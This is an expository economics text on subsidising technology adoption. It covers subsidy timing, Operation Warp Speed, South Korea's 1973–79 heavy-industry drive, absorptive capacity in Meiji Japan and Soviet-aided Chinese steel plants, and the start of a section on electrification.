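In the machine example, a subsidy of more than 5 that is available only this year makes the firm buy now. If the government offers a subsidy of 5 in both years, the price still falls by 20, from 95 to 75, and the firm still waits. Announcing that the subsidy will start next year makes waiting more attractive. A firm that earns 22 a year from the machine would have bought now, since 22 is more than the price drop of 20, but a subsidy of 5 next year raises the drop to 25 and makes it wait. The timing of a subsidy therefore matters as much as its size. A permanent subsidy mainly brings in buyers who would never have found the machine profitable without it, which raises the eventual level of adoption.

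Subsidies also go to firms that would have bought anyway. Suppose 30 firms earn more than 20 a year from the machine and another 20 earn between 15 and 20. A one-year subsidy of 5 per firm costs 250, of which 150 goes to the first 30 firms. The subsidy brings forward the other 20 purchases by a year at a cost of 12.5 each, more than twice what each firm receives.

One remedy is to start with a low subsidy, which attracts the most eager buyers, and raise it later for the reluctant ones. Langer and Lemoine (2018), in *Dynamic Technology Subsidies*, explain how this avoids overpaying the eager buyers. But in the model in *Adoption subsidy versus technology standards under asymmetric information* (2008), firms that expect higher subsidies later postpone their investment, so the policy maker may do better to commit to a policy in advance.

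The model in *Optimal Price Subsidy Policy for Accelerating the Diffusion Of Innovation* leads to the opposite schedule, a subsidy that never rises over time. Early buyers in this model tell others about the technology, and costs fall as producers gain experience, so an early purchase is worth more than a late one. The better schedule depends largely on whether early purchases help later buyers.

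If one company controls the technology, it can raise its price and keep part of the subsidy. David and Stoneman (1985), in *Subsidisation vs Information Provision as Instruments of Technology Policy*, compared subsidies with campaigns to inform potential buyers and concluded that the effects of both depend heavily on the market structure of the supplying industry. David notes that if the state strengthens a supplier's patents while paying to advertise the technology's benefits, the supplier may set a higher initial price, which may slow adoption.

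### When faster adoption is worth buying

A firm that waits because a better machine is coming saves real resources. Paying it to buy early means society spends 100 on something it could have had for 80 a year later. David's test for intervention is whether private buyers would choose to wait longer than is best for society, and he concludes that faster adoption "will not invariably be" better.

The pace of adoption that suits individual buyers can differ from the pace that is best for society. Early buyers may lower costs for later ones as producers gain experience, or each buyer may be waiting for the others, which is a coordination failure. Delay can also hurt people who have no part in the decision, as when a factory postpones cleaner equipment.

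An early rush can also commit everyone to an inferior version of a technology, a risk that a hurried buyer doesn't see. David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he considers awkward and attributes to accidents of typewriter history. He adds that imposing a standard too soon can close off investment in alternatives, while waiting too long can slow technologies that need one, such as communication networks. No general rule settles the matter, and he argues for judging each industry separately.

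### Operation Warp Speed

Few technologies have had a stronger case for speed than COVID-19 vaccines. The American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. If an earlier vaccine restored 1% of output, each month saved was worth about $17.5 billion, not counting the lives saved. That is close to the $18 billion budget of Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme.

The government announced the programme on 15 May 2020 and aimed for 300 million doses, the first by January 2021. It backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies: messenger RNA (Moderna, and Pfizer with BioNTech), viral vectors (AstraZeneca and Janssen) and proteins (Novavax, and Sanofi with GSK). Scherer's formula assumes that approaches succeed or fail independently. Two vaccines of the same type might well fail together, so backing three technologies was worth more than backing six vaccines of one kind.

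Companies overlapped the phases of their trials. The government also paid for production lines and doses before the trials ended, so a failed vaccine would have meant wasted factories and stock. It committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, but American regulators never authorised either vaccine. Novavax's vaccine arrived only in July 2022, long after most people who wanted a vaccine had received one.

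Regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, took about four years in the 1960s.

Much of that difference had causes other than Warp Speed. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, so they knew which protein to target, and by 2017 they had found a way to hold it in the right shape. Work on messenger RNA went back decades. Moderna started its first human trial on 16 March 2020, two months before Warp Speed existed. Pfizer took no federal money for development and finished first, although a $1.95 billion federal order, payable once regulators authorised the vaccine, assured it of a buyer. The virus was also spreading so widely that large trials recorded enough infections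 to test the vaccines within months. Warp Speed probably did more to increase the number of doses available in early 2021 than to bring forward the first one.

Administering the doses was a separate problem. By the end of 2020 about 3 million Americans had received a first dose, against an official goal of 20 million, while millions of delivered doses sat unused. Supply then limited vaccination until the spring. Daily vaccinations peaked at more than 3 million in mid-April 2021 and fell well below 1 million by early July, although the vaccines were free and every adult could get one. By May 2023 about 81% of Americans had received at least one dose, and about 70% had completed the first course. Only about 17% had taken the updated booster introduced the previous autumn.

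Surveys by the health research organisation KFF suggest why. In December 2020, 39% of adults said they would wait and see how the vaccines worked for others, but by June 2021 only 10% did. These people were acting on the option value of delay, and most stopped waiting once they had seen the vaccines in use. The share who said they would definitely not get vaccinated barely changed, from 15% to 14%, and a larger supply of doses could not change their minds. Speed put some people off, since many unvaccinated adults said the vaccines were too new. Trust is one of Dierickx and Cool's examples of something that money can't buy directly, because customers give it only after a history of honest dealings.

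## Coordination failure and South Korea's heavy-industry drive

The case for subsidizing technology adoption is stronger when there is a coordination failure, with each firm waiting for others to adopt first. The classic remedy is a big push, a temporary subsidy that gets enough firms to adopt at once that the rest follow without support. South Korea's heavy-industry drive from 1973 to 1979 is one of the most closely studied attempts, partly because firms had to file their foreign technology contracts with the government.

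### Why a temporary subsidy might last

The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan described the problem in 1943, while considering how to industrialise Eastern and South-Eastern Europe after the war. If an investor moves 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a shoe factory, the workers will spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory can't sell what it makes. If a million workers moved into many factories that together made most of what workers buy, each factory's workers would be the others' customers, but no single investor has a reason to build the first factory.

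Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned this into a formal model in 1989 and found that shared demand isn't enough by itself. A factory that loses money reduces total income, so it can't make the next factory profitable unless it pays higher wages than farming did or helps pay for a railway that other factories use. The shoe-factory story is also weaker for a country that exports, because foreigners can buy the shoes. In South Korea, which depended heavily on exports, a coordination failure would need another cause, such as know-how that passes between firms.

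Suppose 100 firms can each use a new process that costs 100 a year. Ten are efficient enough to profit from it whatever the others do. The process is worth 80 a year to each of the other 90, plus 0.5 for every 1% of firms that used it the year before. Earlier use adds value because trained workers change jobs and local suppliers learn to make the parts.

When only the ten efficient firms use the process, it is worth 85 to each of the other 90, less than its cost of 100, so they stay out. When all 100 firms use it, it is worth 130 to each of those 90, so they keep using it. Adoption can therefore stay at either 10% or 100% indefinitely. The tipping point is 40%, where the process is worth exactly 100. A one-year subsidy of 16 per firm leads all 90 to adopt the process, and they keep using it the next year without the subsidy. If the government subsidises only 20 of them, adoption reaches 30%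 and the process is worth 95, so those 20 firms drop out when the subsidy ends.

The subsidy has a lasting effect only if the spillover falls in a middle range. If each 1% of users adds less than 0.2, the process is worth less than 100 even when everyone uses it, so firms abandon it once the subsidy ends. If each 1% adds more than 2, the first ten users are enough to attract the rest, and the subsidy only speeds up adoption that would have happened anyway. The direct gain to a firm, before any spillover, must also fall between 50 and 95 when the spillover is 0.5.

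Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, prove a similar result for a whole economy. Firms in their model differ in productivity and pay a fixed cost to adopt, and each firm becomes more productive the more firms adopted in the previous period. Two stable outcomes exist only when the direct gain from adoption and the spillover are both in a middle range. The result also depends on whether firms pay the adoption cost in goods or labour. If they pay in goods, spillovers make those goods cheaper and adoption easier. If they pay entirely in labour, spillovers raise wages, which exactly cancels the benefit. A larger market lowers the tipping point, since a firm that sells more gains more from a better process.

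### The drive of 1973 to 1979

The drive had military origins. In 1969 President Richard Nixon told America's Asian allies that they could no longer count on direct US military support. South Korea had no arms industry and faced a well-armed North. President Park Chung-hee, who had narrowly won a third term in 1971, suspended the constitution in October 1972 and announced the drive in January 1973.

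South Korea's heavy-industry drive targeted six sectors: steel, non-ferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), planners chose them because arms makers would need their products and because Japan had already succeeded with similar industries.

In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked an early plan for an integrated steel mill, and the World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The International Monetary Fund, the American aid agency and several European countries also refused to finance early schemes.

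Until then Korea had offered much the same incentives to exporters in every industry. The drive directed cheap credit to the chosen sectors. Policy loans, which the government used to pursue its own goals, made up half of all domestic credit, though not all of them went to heavy industry. Their interest rates averaged about 5 percentage points below those on benchmark loans, and borrowers had longer to repay. Strategic industries could also choose a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit for machinery or faster depreciation, and the government waived most of their import duties.

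The drive ended abruptly after Park's assassination in October 1979. The new government abolished the special loan rates and began to liberalize banking and trade. If the targeted industries had depended on the subsidies, they should have declined in the 1980s.

### What happened to the targeted industries

Lane compared targeted and untargeted manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986, measuring how the gap between them changed relative to 1972. This method assumes that the two groups would have kept growing in parallel without the drive, as they had from 1967 to 1972.

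Targeted and untargeted industries diverged after 1973. In the more detailed of the two datasets, output in targeted industries rose 128% relative to untargeted ones, and value added per worker rose 17%. The other dataset, which has broader industry categories but starts three years earlier, shows a smaller output gain of about 77% and a similar gain per worker. The gap remained after the subsidies ended.

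Much of the growth came from using more inputs. Relative to untargeted industries, targeted industries increased employment by 64%, investment by 81% and spending on materials by 109%. Lane estimates that from 1980 to 1986, plants in targeted industries were 0% to 6% more productive than others after accounting for labour and capital, depending on the method. The drive therefore made these industries much larger and probably somewhat more efficient.

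Export success took longer. Economists measure comparative advantage by dividing a product's share of a country's exports by its share of world exports, and a ratio above 1 indicates an advantage. Before 1973, South Korea's average ratio for the targeted products was 0.4. The drive raised the chance of a ratio above 1 by about 10.6 percentage points, but the gains were largest in the 1980s, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the benefit. The planners wanted heavy industry to supply half of manufacturing exports by 1980, and it supplied more than half by 1983.

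Heavy industry might have been growing everywhere, so Lane also compared the gap between Korea's targeted and untargeted exports with the same gap in other countries. Korea's targeted products were roughly 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage than the same products in countries at a similar level of development.

This comparison controls for worldwide trends but not for advantages specific to Korea, such as a rich neighbour willing to sell it technology. Planners may also have picked industries that were about to grow quickly. The lenders' refusals suggest that outsiders didn't expect this growth, although Korean officials who had studied Japan evidently did.

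### Buying know-how

Heavy manufacturing's share of GDP rose from 6% to 13% during the drive. To trace how firms in the sector acquired new technology, Choi and Shim digitised the contracts between Korean firms and foreign suppliers. From 1970 to 1982, 587 firms signed 1,634 contracts, 57% of them with Japanese companies and 21% with American ones. The number of new contracts in heavy manufacturing rose fourfold during the drive, while the number in light manufacturing stayed stable.

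About 95% of the contracts were for blueprints or training, and none covered equipment, which firms bought separately. The foreign seller had to make sure that the Korean firm could make a specified product to an agreed quality by an agreed date, so Korean firms could buy some of the know-how that a rival can't get simply by spending more on machines. Whether they could use it depended on their absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and adapt outside knowledge.

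Firms that had received government credit signed about half of the contracts between 1973 and 1979, and firms without it signed the rest. This could be because subsidised adopters drew others in, or because many firms would have bought the technology anyway.

Choi and Shim compared firms that got foreign technology under contract with similar firms in the same region and sector whose contracts fell through because the foreign company pulled out, for example after going bankrupt. They did this because better firms are more likely to sign contracts, so simply comparing firms with and without contracts would mislead. Seven years later, firms that got the technology had 61% higher sales than those that lost their contracts, and their measured productivity had doubled. The gains built up over about four years, which may be how long firms took to absorb the technology. The sample is small, with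 106 firms in 38 matched groups.

Measuring spillovers is harder, because firms in a thriving region may all adopt and grow for the same reason. To separate spillovers from such shared causes, Choi and Shim used Korea's business groups. Samsung had electronics firms in Suwon and in Ulsan, 283 km apart. A group-wide decision to adopt new technology would affect Ulsan for reasons unrelated to conditions there. Using such variation, they estimated that a rise of one percentage point in the share of local firms that had adopted raised the sales of non-adopters by 2.7%. It also raised a firm's chance of signing a new contract by 0.85 percentage points, compared with an average of 6% a year.

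These estimates depend heavily on the business-group method. The plain correlation between local adoption and other firms' sales is only about a seventh as large and is not statistically significant, and the plain correlation for new contracts is about zero. There are reasons to expect the plain correlation to be too low, such as gaps in the data on early adopters. But if the groups' expansion helped their neighbours in ways unrelated to technology, the estimates would include that benefit as a technology spillover. The result holds after controlling for the groups' share of local sales, credit and trade policy.

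The steelmaker POSCO shows how a spillover can happen. It signed a contract with Nippon Steel in 1968, with government help to pay for equipment, and began production in 1973. Engineers who had trained at POSCO moved to smaller firms nearby, which started making equipment that Korea had previously imported. When POSCO planned another expansion in 1980, it no longer received government credit, but local firms could supply 35% of the equipment by value, up from 12% in 1968. Cheaper local equipment helped make the expansion affordable.

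Even so, the evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that most firms couldn't borrow. Adoption paid very well, yet only 16% of heavy manufacturing firms ever adopted. Government-guaranteed foreign loans cost about 1% a year after inflation, compared with about 5.5% at a Korean bank, and informal lenders charged nominal rates of 30 to 40%. If credit was the obstacle, cheap loans would help each borrower separately, with no tipping point to pass, and there would be less reason to expect adoption to continue once the loans stopped.

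### How much the subsidies changed

Choi and Shim fitted their model to Korean data, then ran it again without the subsidies. In the fitted model, the subsidies equal about 0.6% of GDP a year, close to a rough estimate based on the interest firms saved. Without them, heavy manufacturing's share of GDP ends up 27% lower, a difference of 3.59 percentage points.

In an earlier draft, Choi and Shim (2024), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, the subsidies were larger and the effects much smaller.

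| | 2024 draft | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies, share of GDP | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Gain in heavy manufacturing's share of GDP | 8.6% | 27% |
| Gain in exports as a share of the sector's output | 16.2% | 39% |
| Gain in national welfare | 1.27% | 14.6% |

The increase must come largely from the model, because the firm-level evidence is no stronger. The spillover estimates are identical in both drafts, and the estimated effect of adoption on winners' sales fell from 91% to 61%. The 2026 model includes distortions, such as financing problems, that weigh more heavily on productive firms. The introduction to the 2024 draft mentions no such distortions, but the 2026 paper does not explain how much this or any other change contributed.

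The 2026 result is sensitive to those distortions. Making them 10% worse during the drive cuts the gain from 3.59 points to between 1.6 and 1.9. The gain is 2.46 points without the new highway between Seoul and Busan and 3.06 with tariffs held at their 1972 level. It disappears if regions can't trade heavy goods with one another. Holding foreign demand at its 1972 level reduces the gain least, to 3.41 points, although in the 2024 draft foreign demand mattered more than either tariffs or the highway.

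Another weak point is the model's assumption that adoption raises productivity by 25%, an average across several specifications. In the model, a 61% rise in sales corresponds to a productivity gain of roughly 15%. Choi and Shim tested other values and still found two stable outcomes in most cases, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

Both versions imply that the subsidies had a lasting effect, mainly by raising the level at which the economy settled. This is closer to raising the eventual level of adoption than to speeding it up, and the model economy doesn't settle until about 24 years after 1980. The gains are very uneven. Only four of 86 regions end up with a larger heavy-industry share than they would have had without the subsidies, and the effect on regional welfare ranges from a loss of 1.2% to a gain of 83.8%.

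The form of the subsidy matters as well. In the 2024 draft, Choi and Shim found that the same rate of subsidy for all heavy manufacturers, whether or not they adopted new technology, didn't produce a big push. It lowered every firm's costs, which intensified competition and made adoption less attractive.

### Misallocation, crisis and the sceptics

An industry's productivity depends on how productive each plant is and on which plants get the capital. In *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (2021), Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin found that output and plant productivity rose faster in the targeted industries and regions, but that capital and labour became more poorly distributed among plants, especially new ones. As a result, the overall productivity of those industries and regions did not rise relative to the others.

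Lane finds a gentle rise in industry productivity, but it becomes significant only after 1979. Choi and Shim's model can't settle the disagreement because it assumes that subsidies go only to firms productive enough to adopt new technology. This leaves out badly directed subsidies, so the model's estimate is best read as an upper bound.

The drive also ended in a crisis. Oil prices rose steeply in 1979, the rice harvest failed in 1980, and the economy shrank that year while consumer prices rose by almost 30%. Critics blame the drive for part of this, because it had expanded credit rapidly and left new heavy plants with too few orders. Park's government had started to scale it back with a stabilisation plan in April 1979, six months before he was assassinated. The drive therefore ended partly because of its results, as well as because of the assassination.

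Comparisons between industries can't measure any harm that inflation or debt did equally to targeted and untargeted industries, because it cancels out. Lane says he has not counted the costs or studied the effect on the economy as a whole. The 0.6% of GDP figure also excludes the later rescues of failing business groups.

Other industries might have used the money better. Lane found that investment in untargeted industries didn't fall during the drive, even in those that needed a lot of capital. This is evidence against severe crowding out, but it doesn't show how much those industries would have invested if they had received more of the cheap credit. He also reports Jung-ho Yoo's 1990 argument that the drive may have hurt Korea's exports compared with those of similar economies.

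Anne Krueger and Howard Pack are among the best-known sceptics of East Asian industrial policy. Krueger attributed the region's growth mainly to openness to trade. Pack found that the industries South Korea and Japan targeted had weak links to the rest of manufacturing, which left little room for wider benefits.

Lane's results partly answer Pack. After 1973, untargeted industries that bought more from the targeted ones grew faster. Each extra percentage point of such purchases, as a share of an industry's output, was associated with about 4% more value added. But firms that supplied the targeted sectors gained little, and prices in the industries that bought from the targeted sectors had started to fall before the drive, so the drive can't be the only cause. Krueger's point is compatible with a successful push, since the subsidies in the 2026 model achieve more when tariffs fall and firms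 can sell in larger markets.

The strongest evidence of lasting effects comes from individual firms. In *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (2025), Jaedo Choi and Andrei Levchenko found that 30 years after the subsidies ended, firms that had received them were still larger than firms that never had. Their explanation is that firms learned by producing, and that without help many couldn't have borrowed enough to get through the early years. Lane's data also link experience to lower costs, more strongly in the targeted industries.

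If this explanation is right, a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects even without a coordination failure. A government that copies the drive to fix a coordination failure has to push enough firms past a tipping point together, whereas one that wants to help firms learn can support them one at a time but has to choose those that will learn.

### When a country catches up

In 1973, South Korea could buy technology that firms elsewhere had already perfected. The gains from doing so shrink as a country catches up, because purchased technology can raise a firm at most to the level of those already using it. Using a model based on Korean technology contracts, Choi and Shim (2026), in *From Adoption to Innovation*, find that adoption subsidies become less effective for this reason and because foreign sellers raise their fees as the gap narrows. An earlier version of the paper, Choi and Shim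 (2022), attributes the higher fees to competition, since a seller loses more by equipping a buyer that can soon become a rival.

Adoption's share of South Korea's productivity growth fell from 31% to 5% between 1973 and 2023, while the share from domestic innovation rose from 2% to 24%. The government shifted its subsidies from adoption to innovation over this period, and Choi and Shim estimate that this raised welfare by 6.2%.

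## Absorptive capacity: learning to use foreign technology in Japan, China and Italy

When South Korean firms bought foreign technology in the 1970s, they paid mostly for blueprints and training. The same contracts would have been worth much less to firms that lacked absorptive capacity because their engineers couldn't follow the blueprints.

### Why machines alone lose their value

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularized the term in a 1990 article, argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends mostly on what it already knows. Research therefore produces inventions and also keeps a firm able to understand other people's. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice the advances it has missed.

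Absorptive capacity is separate from access to machines or money. A cotton mill with a cheap loan and an imported spinning frame gains little if nobody there can adjust the frame to the local cotton. Money can build absorptive capacity by paying for teachers and schools, but this takes years.

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had put a similar idea into an equation in 1966:

dA/dt = c·(T − A)

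Here A is the level of technology a country uses, T is the best available, and c is the share of the gap between them that the country closes each year. They assumed that c rises with education, partly because better-educated American farmers had adopted new methods sooner. If T grows at a rate g, the country ends up at a fixed fraction of the best level, c/(c + g). With g at 2% a year, a country with c of 2% ends up at half the best level, and one with c of 6% at three quarters.

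Suppose a country at 50% receives a shipment of machines that lifts it to 70% overnight but leaves c at 2%. A second country, also at 50%, gets no machines but trains its people until c is 6%. The equation gives these levels, as a share of the best available:

| Years later | Machines only | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | 58% |
| 10 | 63% | 64% |
| 20 | 59% | 70% |
| 40 | 54% | 74% |

The machines lose their value because the best technology keeps improving and the country is no better at keeping up. An evaluation after five years would favour the machines, and one after twenty would favour the training. (The values are illustrative, and the example assumes that training takes effect at once, which flatters it.)

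### Meiji Japan's translators

Japan's government set out to build absorptive capacity for the whole country. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese language had no words for the railway, the steam engine or the telegraph. Ishikawa Masatatsu, an adviser on Japan's first modern cotton mill, could read Dutch but not English, so he waited a year for a Dutch translation of an English book on spinning. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after he was hired.

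Private publishers were unlikely to solve this problem. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) point out in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that a translator couldn't stop others from paraphrasing his work and selling it. Translators also faced a coordination failure, because technical books are hard to use unless all translators use the same Japanese word for each foreign term.

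A government office called the Institute of Barbarian Books produced an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph. The number of new words entering Japanese rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000. Japanese translators translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and the total reached 608 by 1900. Among translators working between 1870 and 1885 whose careers Juhász and colleagues could trace, 74% worked for the government.

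The Japanese state also paid for education and foreign experts. Elementary school enrolment rose from 39.9% of boys and 15.1% of girls in 1874 to 90.6% and 71.7% in 1890. The government hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors or advisers, because some skills, such as a master spinner's hand movements, can't be learned from a book. Foreign staff accounted for about 2% of government spending in 1876, and education for 11% in 1880. Japan could afford this because of a land tax introduced in 1873. By 1884 its government collected about eight times as much tax per person as China's.

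To test whether translation mattered, Juhász and colleagues worked out which industries had the most to learn by comparing the wording of 460 English-language technical books with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile yarn scored highest because its manuals and the patents used much the same vocabulary, while lead mining and spices were near the bottom. The scores don't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, so they can't simply reflect officials' guesses about which industries would succeed.

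Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points faster. In regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, the score made almost no difference to export growth. Those four languages accounted for 84% of the world's technical books in 1870. In other regions, exports grew about 7 points a year more slowly in industries with higher scores.

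The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the rest, as they did in other poor countries. The pattern reversed around 1890, by which time Japan's national library held 2,823 technical books in Japanese, up from 706 in 1880. The reversal was clear by 1895. Manufactured goods stayed at around a quarter of exports until 1883 and reached about 60% by 1896. Opening to trade in 1858 and the change of government in 1868 are unlikely to explain a shift that came so much later.

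Schooling is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it reached most children in the same decades, and books and the ability to read them were presumably of little use without each other. The falling value of Japan's silver currency also helped its exporters in these years, although China used silver too and had no such boom. The growth rates are very high partly because the industries started from almost nothing.

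Even with these doubts, this is good evidence that public spending on learning can speed up adoption. It fits the way Japan caught up with other rich countries on adoption lags. But the process was slow even under an unusually determined government, with a clear effect on exports coming 24 years after the larger dictionary.

### Subsidies in post-war Japan

*Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996) found little evidence for many observers' view that another kind of state support, led by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), produced Japan's rapid growth after the Second World War. Richard Beason and David Weinstein, who later co-wrote the study of translation, compared 13 sectors from 1955 to 1990 using four kinds of help: cheap government loans, net subsidies, tariff protection and tax relief.

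Support went disproportionately to slow-growing sectors and to those with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling all inputs less than doubles output. Electrical machinery grew fastest but ranked in the lower half for support, while mining grew slowly and ranked near the top for loans and subsidies. Beason and Weinstein found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

The main reply is that governments often help struggling sectors. Suppose a sector that would have grown 2% a year grows 4% with support, while an unsupported sector grows 8%. The support doubled the first sector's growth, but comparing the two sectors would make the support look harmful. The economist Dani Rodrik has made this argument against regressions of growth on policy in general. Some of Japan's support was also meant to cushion declining industries such as coal, so we can learn little from it about what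 help for new industries achieved.

The four measures also leave out one of MITI's main powers in the 1950s, deciding which firms could spend scarce foreign currency on foreign technology licences. This power let MITI bargain with foreign sellers on behalf of a whole industry, but MITI also delayed the company that became Sony when it wanted to license the transistor.

These replies weaken the case that the subsidies failed, but they don't show that the subsidies worked. Japan had closed most of its adoption lag decades before MITI existed, so the ministry was dealing with firms that already knew how to learn from foreign technology.

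### Machines with and without training

Until December 2026, the best-known direct comparison of machines and training came from Italy. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a Marshall Plan-era programme that sent some Italian companies' managers to American firms and gave other companies advanced machines. The paper reported that firms whose managers went kept improving for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new machines levelled off.

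The *American Economic Review* retracted Giorcelli's paper on 1 December 2026. Cantoni (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers: Comment*, found no evidence for the paper's claims that the programme was limited to five provinces and that 1,275 managers took part, and could not locate the participating firms' records. The Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026) reports that a font specialist hired by the journal found digital-era text in nine of ten images of supposed 1950s documents. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

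The Italian results should no longer be used as evidence. The wider evidence on postwar American aid doesn't replace them, because it can't separate the effect of know-how from the effect of money.

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026), which has the same lead author, reports a very similar pattern in China. It examines the "156 Projects", heavy-industry complexes that the Soviet Union helped China build in the 1950s at a cost equal to about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. The retraction doesn't cover this paper, but its numbers rely on restricted plant records that outsiders can't easily check, so they are best treated as provisional until another team has reviewed them.

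The design relies on chance differences in what plants had received by July 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts after a political quarrel. Many deliveries were running late. Of 304 steel plants, 98 had received both Soviet machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither. The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same Soviet blast-furnace works. Baotou got the furnace and the experts. Tangshan got the furnace, but the experts went home before they reached the plant. Fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, which continued to use old Chinese equipment.

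After seven years, plants that received only Soviet machinery produced 12% more steel than plants that received neither machinery nor training, but the advantage was no longer significant after twenty. Plants that also received training produced 19% more than the machinery-only plants within twenty years and 49% more after forty. Giorcelli and Li attribute the difference partly to routines such as preventive maintenance and testing the metal during production, and partly to the trained plants' ability to replace the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete. Nelson and Phelps's equation predicts roughly this path.

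The local benefits are also in doubt. Giorcelli and Li find gains among businesses that traded with the trained plants, but they cite a study by Stephan Heblich and colleagues that found negative long-run spillovers in counties that hosted the projects, compared with similar counties that did not. The study attributes these to the host counties specialising too narrowly.

A randomised trial in India gives better evidence that training can last, although it doesn't compare training with machines. Starting in 2008, consultants taught modern management practices to a group of weaving firms. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that when researchers returned in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but still performed better than the comparison plants. Firms often said they had dropped practices because managers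 had left or directors lacked time. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but rarely to other firms, so a programme can't count on a few trained firms to teach the rest.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958, while Soviet experts were still working in Chinese steel plants, Mao Zedong's government set out to double steel output in a single year, from 5.35 million tonnes to 10.7 million. About 90 million people took part, many running small "backyard" furnaces in villages. They fed the furnaces with local ore, scrap, cooking pots and farm tools, and stripped hillsides of trees for fuel.

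Officials reported 11 million tonnes of steel for the year, but about 3 million of that was useless. Making steel means removing most of the carbon from molten iron and keeping impurities such as sulphur low, which takes high temperatures, suitable materials and a way to test the metal. The backyard furnaces melted down usable tools but could produce only pig iron, which is brittle, and much of it was too poor for any factory to use.

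The campaign also took workers away from the harvest and helped cause a famine. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

The Great Leap Forward is a stark modern example of mobilisation without know-how, but it is a poor measure of how much know-how matters, because so much else went wrong. The Communist Party set impossible targets and punished officials who reported bad news, and the state took grain from villages on the basis of invented harvest figures. Better-trained furnace crews would have made better iron but would not have prevented the famine.

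China's experience also shows that technical knowledge does not always raise incomes. The government copied parts of the Meiji model, and the number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Yet Chinese income per person in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies and conclude that access to technical knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since it can explain both Japan's success and China's failure.

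### Ding's argument about engineering skills

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to competition between great powers. He argues that general-purpose technologies have mostly helped the countries that spread them most widely, whether or not those countries led in invention. He attributes the difference to a broad supply of ordinary engineers and to the schools and professional bodies that trained them and set common standards.

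Ding compares three periods. In the first industrial revolution, France had the better scientific schools, but Britain had more people who could build and repair machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, while American colleges trained many mechanical engineers and American factories took up machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American universities trained far more software engineers, and American businesses used computers more widely. He expects AI to favour the United States over China for the same reason.

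Meiji Japan invented almost none of the technology it adopted, and its government spent heavily on schools and manuals that any entrepreneur could use. In the 1890s, cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than mills without one, although this may be partly because better mills could attract engineers.

South Korea fits less neatly, because its heavy industry grew quickly even though few firms in it bought foreign technology. The Chinese steel study, if its results hold up, also describes lasting gains from training the staff of 98 plants in a country with very few engineers. A steelworks concentrates production in one place, so a small trained group can run it. Electric motors and computers are used in almost every kind of business, and each business has to fit them into its own work. A government can therefore develop a steel industry faster by training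 a few thousand people, but to spread a general-purpose technology quickly it probably needs engineers in most firms.

We can't tell from these cases whether skills decided which country pulled ahead. They all involve countries catching up with technology that others had already perfected, whereas Ding's theory is about rivals near the frontier. Ding's three historical contests are also too few to separate the effect of skills from that of other differences between the countries. The American victory over Japan is the weakest evidence of the three, because Japan's property and stock market crash after 1990 and its ageing population would have slowed its growth however many software engineers it had trained. Mao's China is evidence against any claim that skills are decisive on their own.

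## Access and use: national electrification drives

Unlike a steelworks, a power grid brings benefits only when people use it in millions of separate homes, farms and shops. A government can build the power lines, but the people who live along them decide whether to connect, which appliances to buy and how to use the power. National electrification drives are therefore a good test of which stages of adoption public money can speed up.

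### Coverage, access, use and payoff

A home is covered when a power line runs close enough for it to connect, and it has access once it has a working connection. The spread of electricity is the share of homes with access. Use is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 10-watt bulb burning four hours a day uses 1.2 kWh a month, while the average American home uses nearly 900. For households, the payoff includes gains in well-being as well as income.

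Official figures often fail to distinguish between access and use. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) reports that by 2004 electricity had reached about 467,000 Indian villages, nearly four fifths of the total, yet 57% of rural households had no connection. The two figures differ partly because India's government counted a village as electrified once a tenth of its households had power.

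### Why American utilities skipped farms

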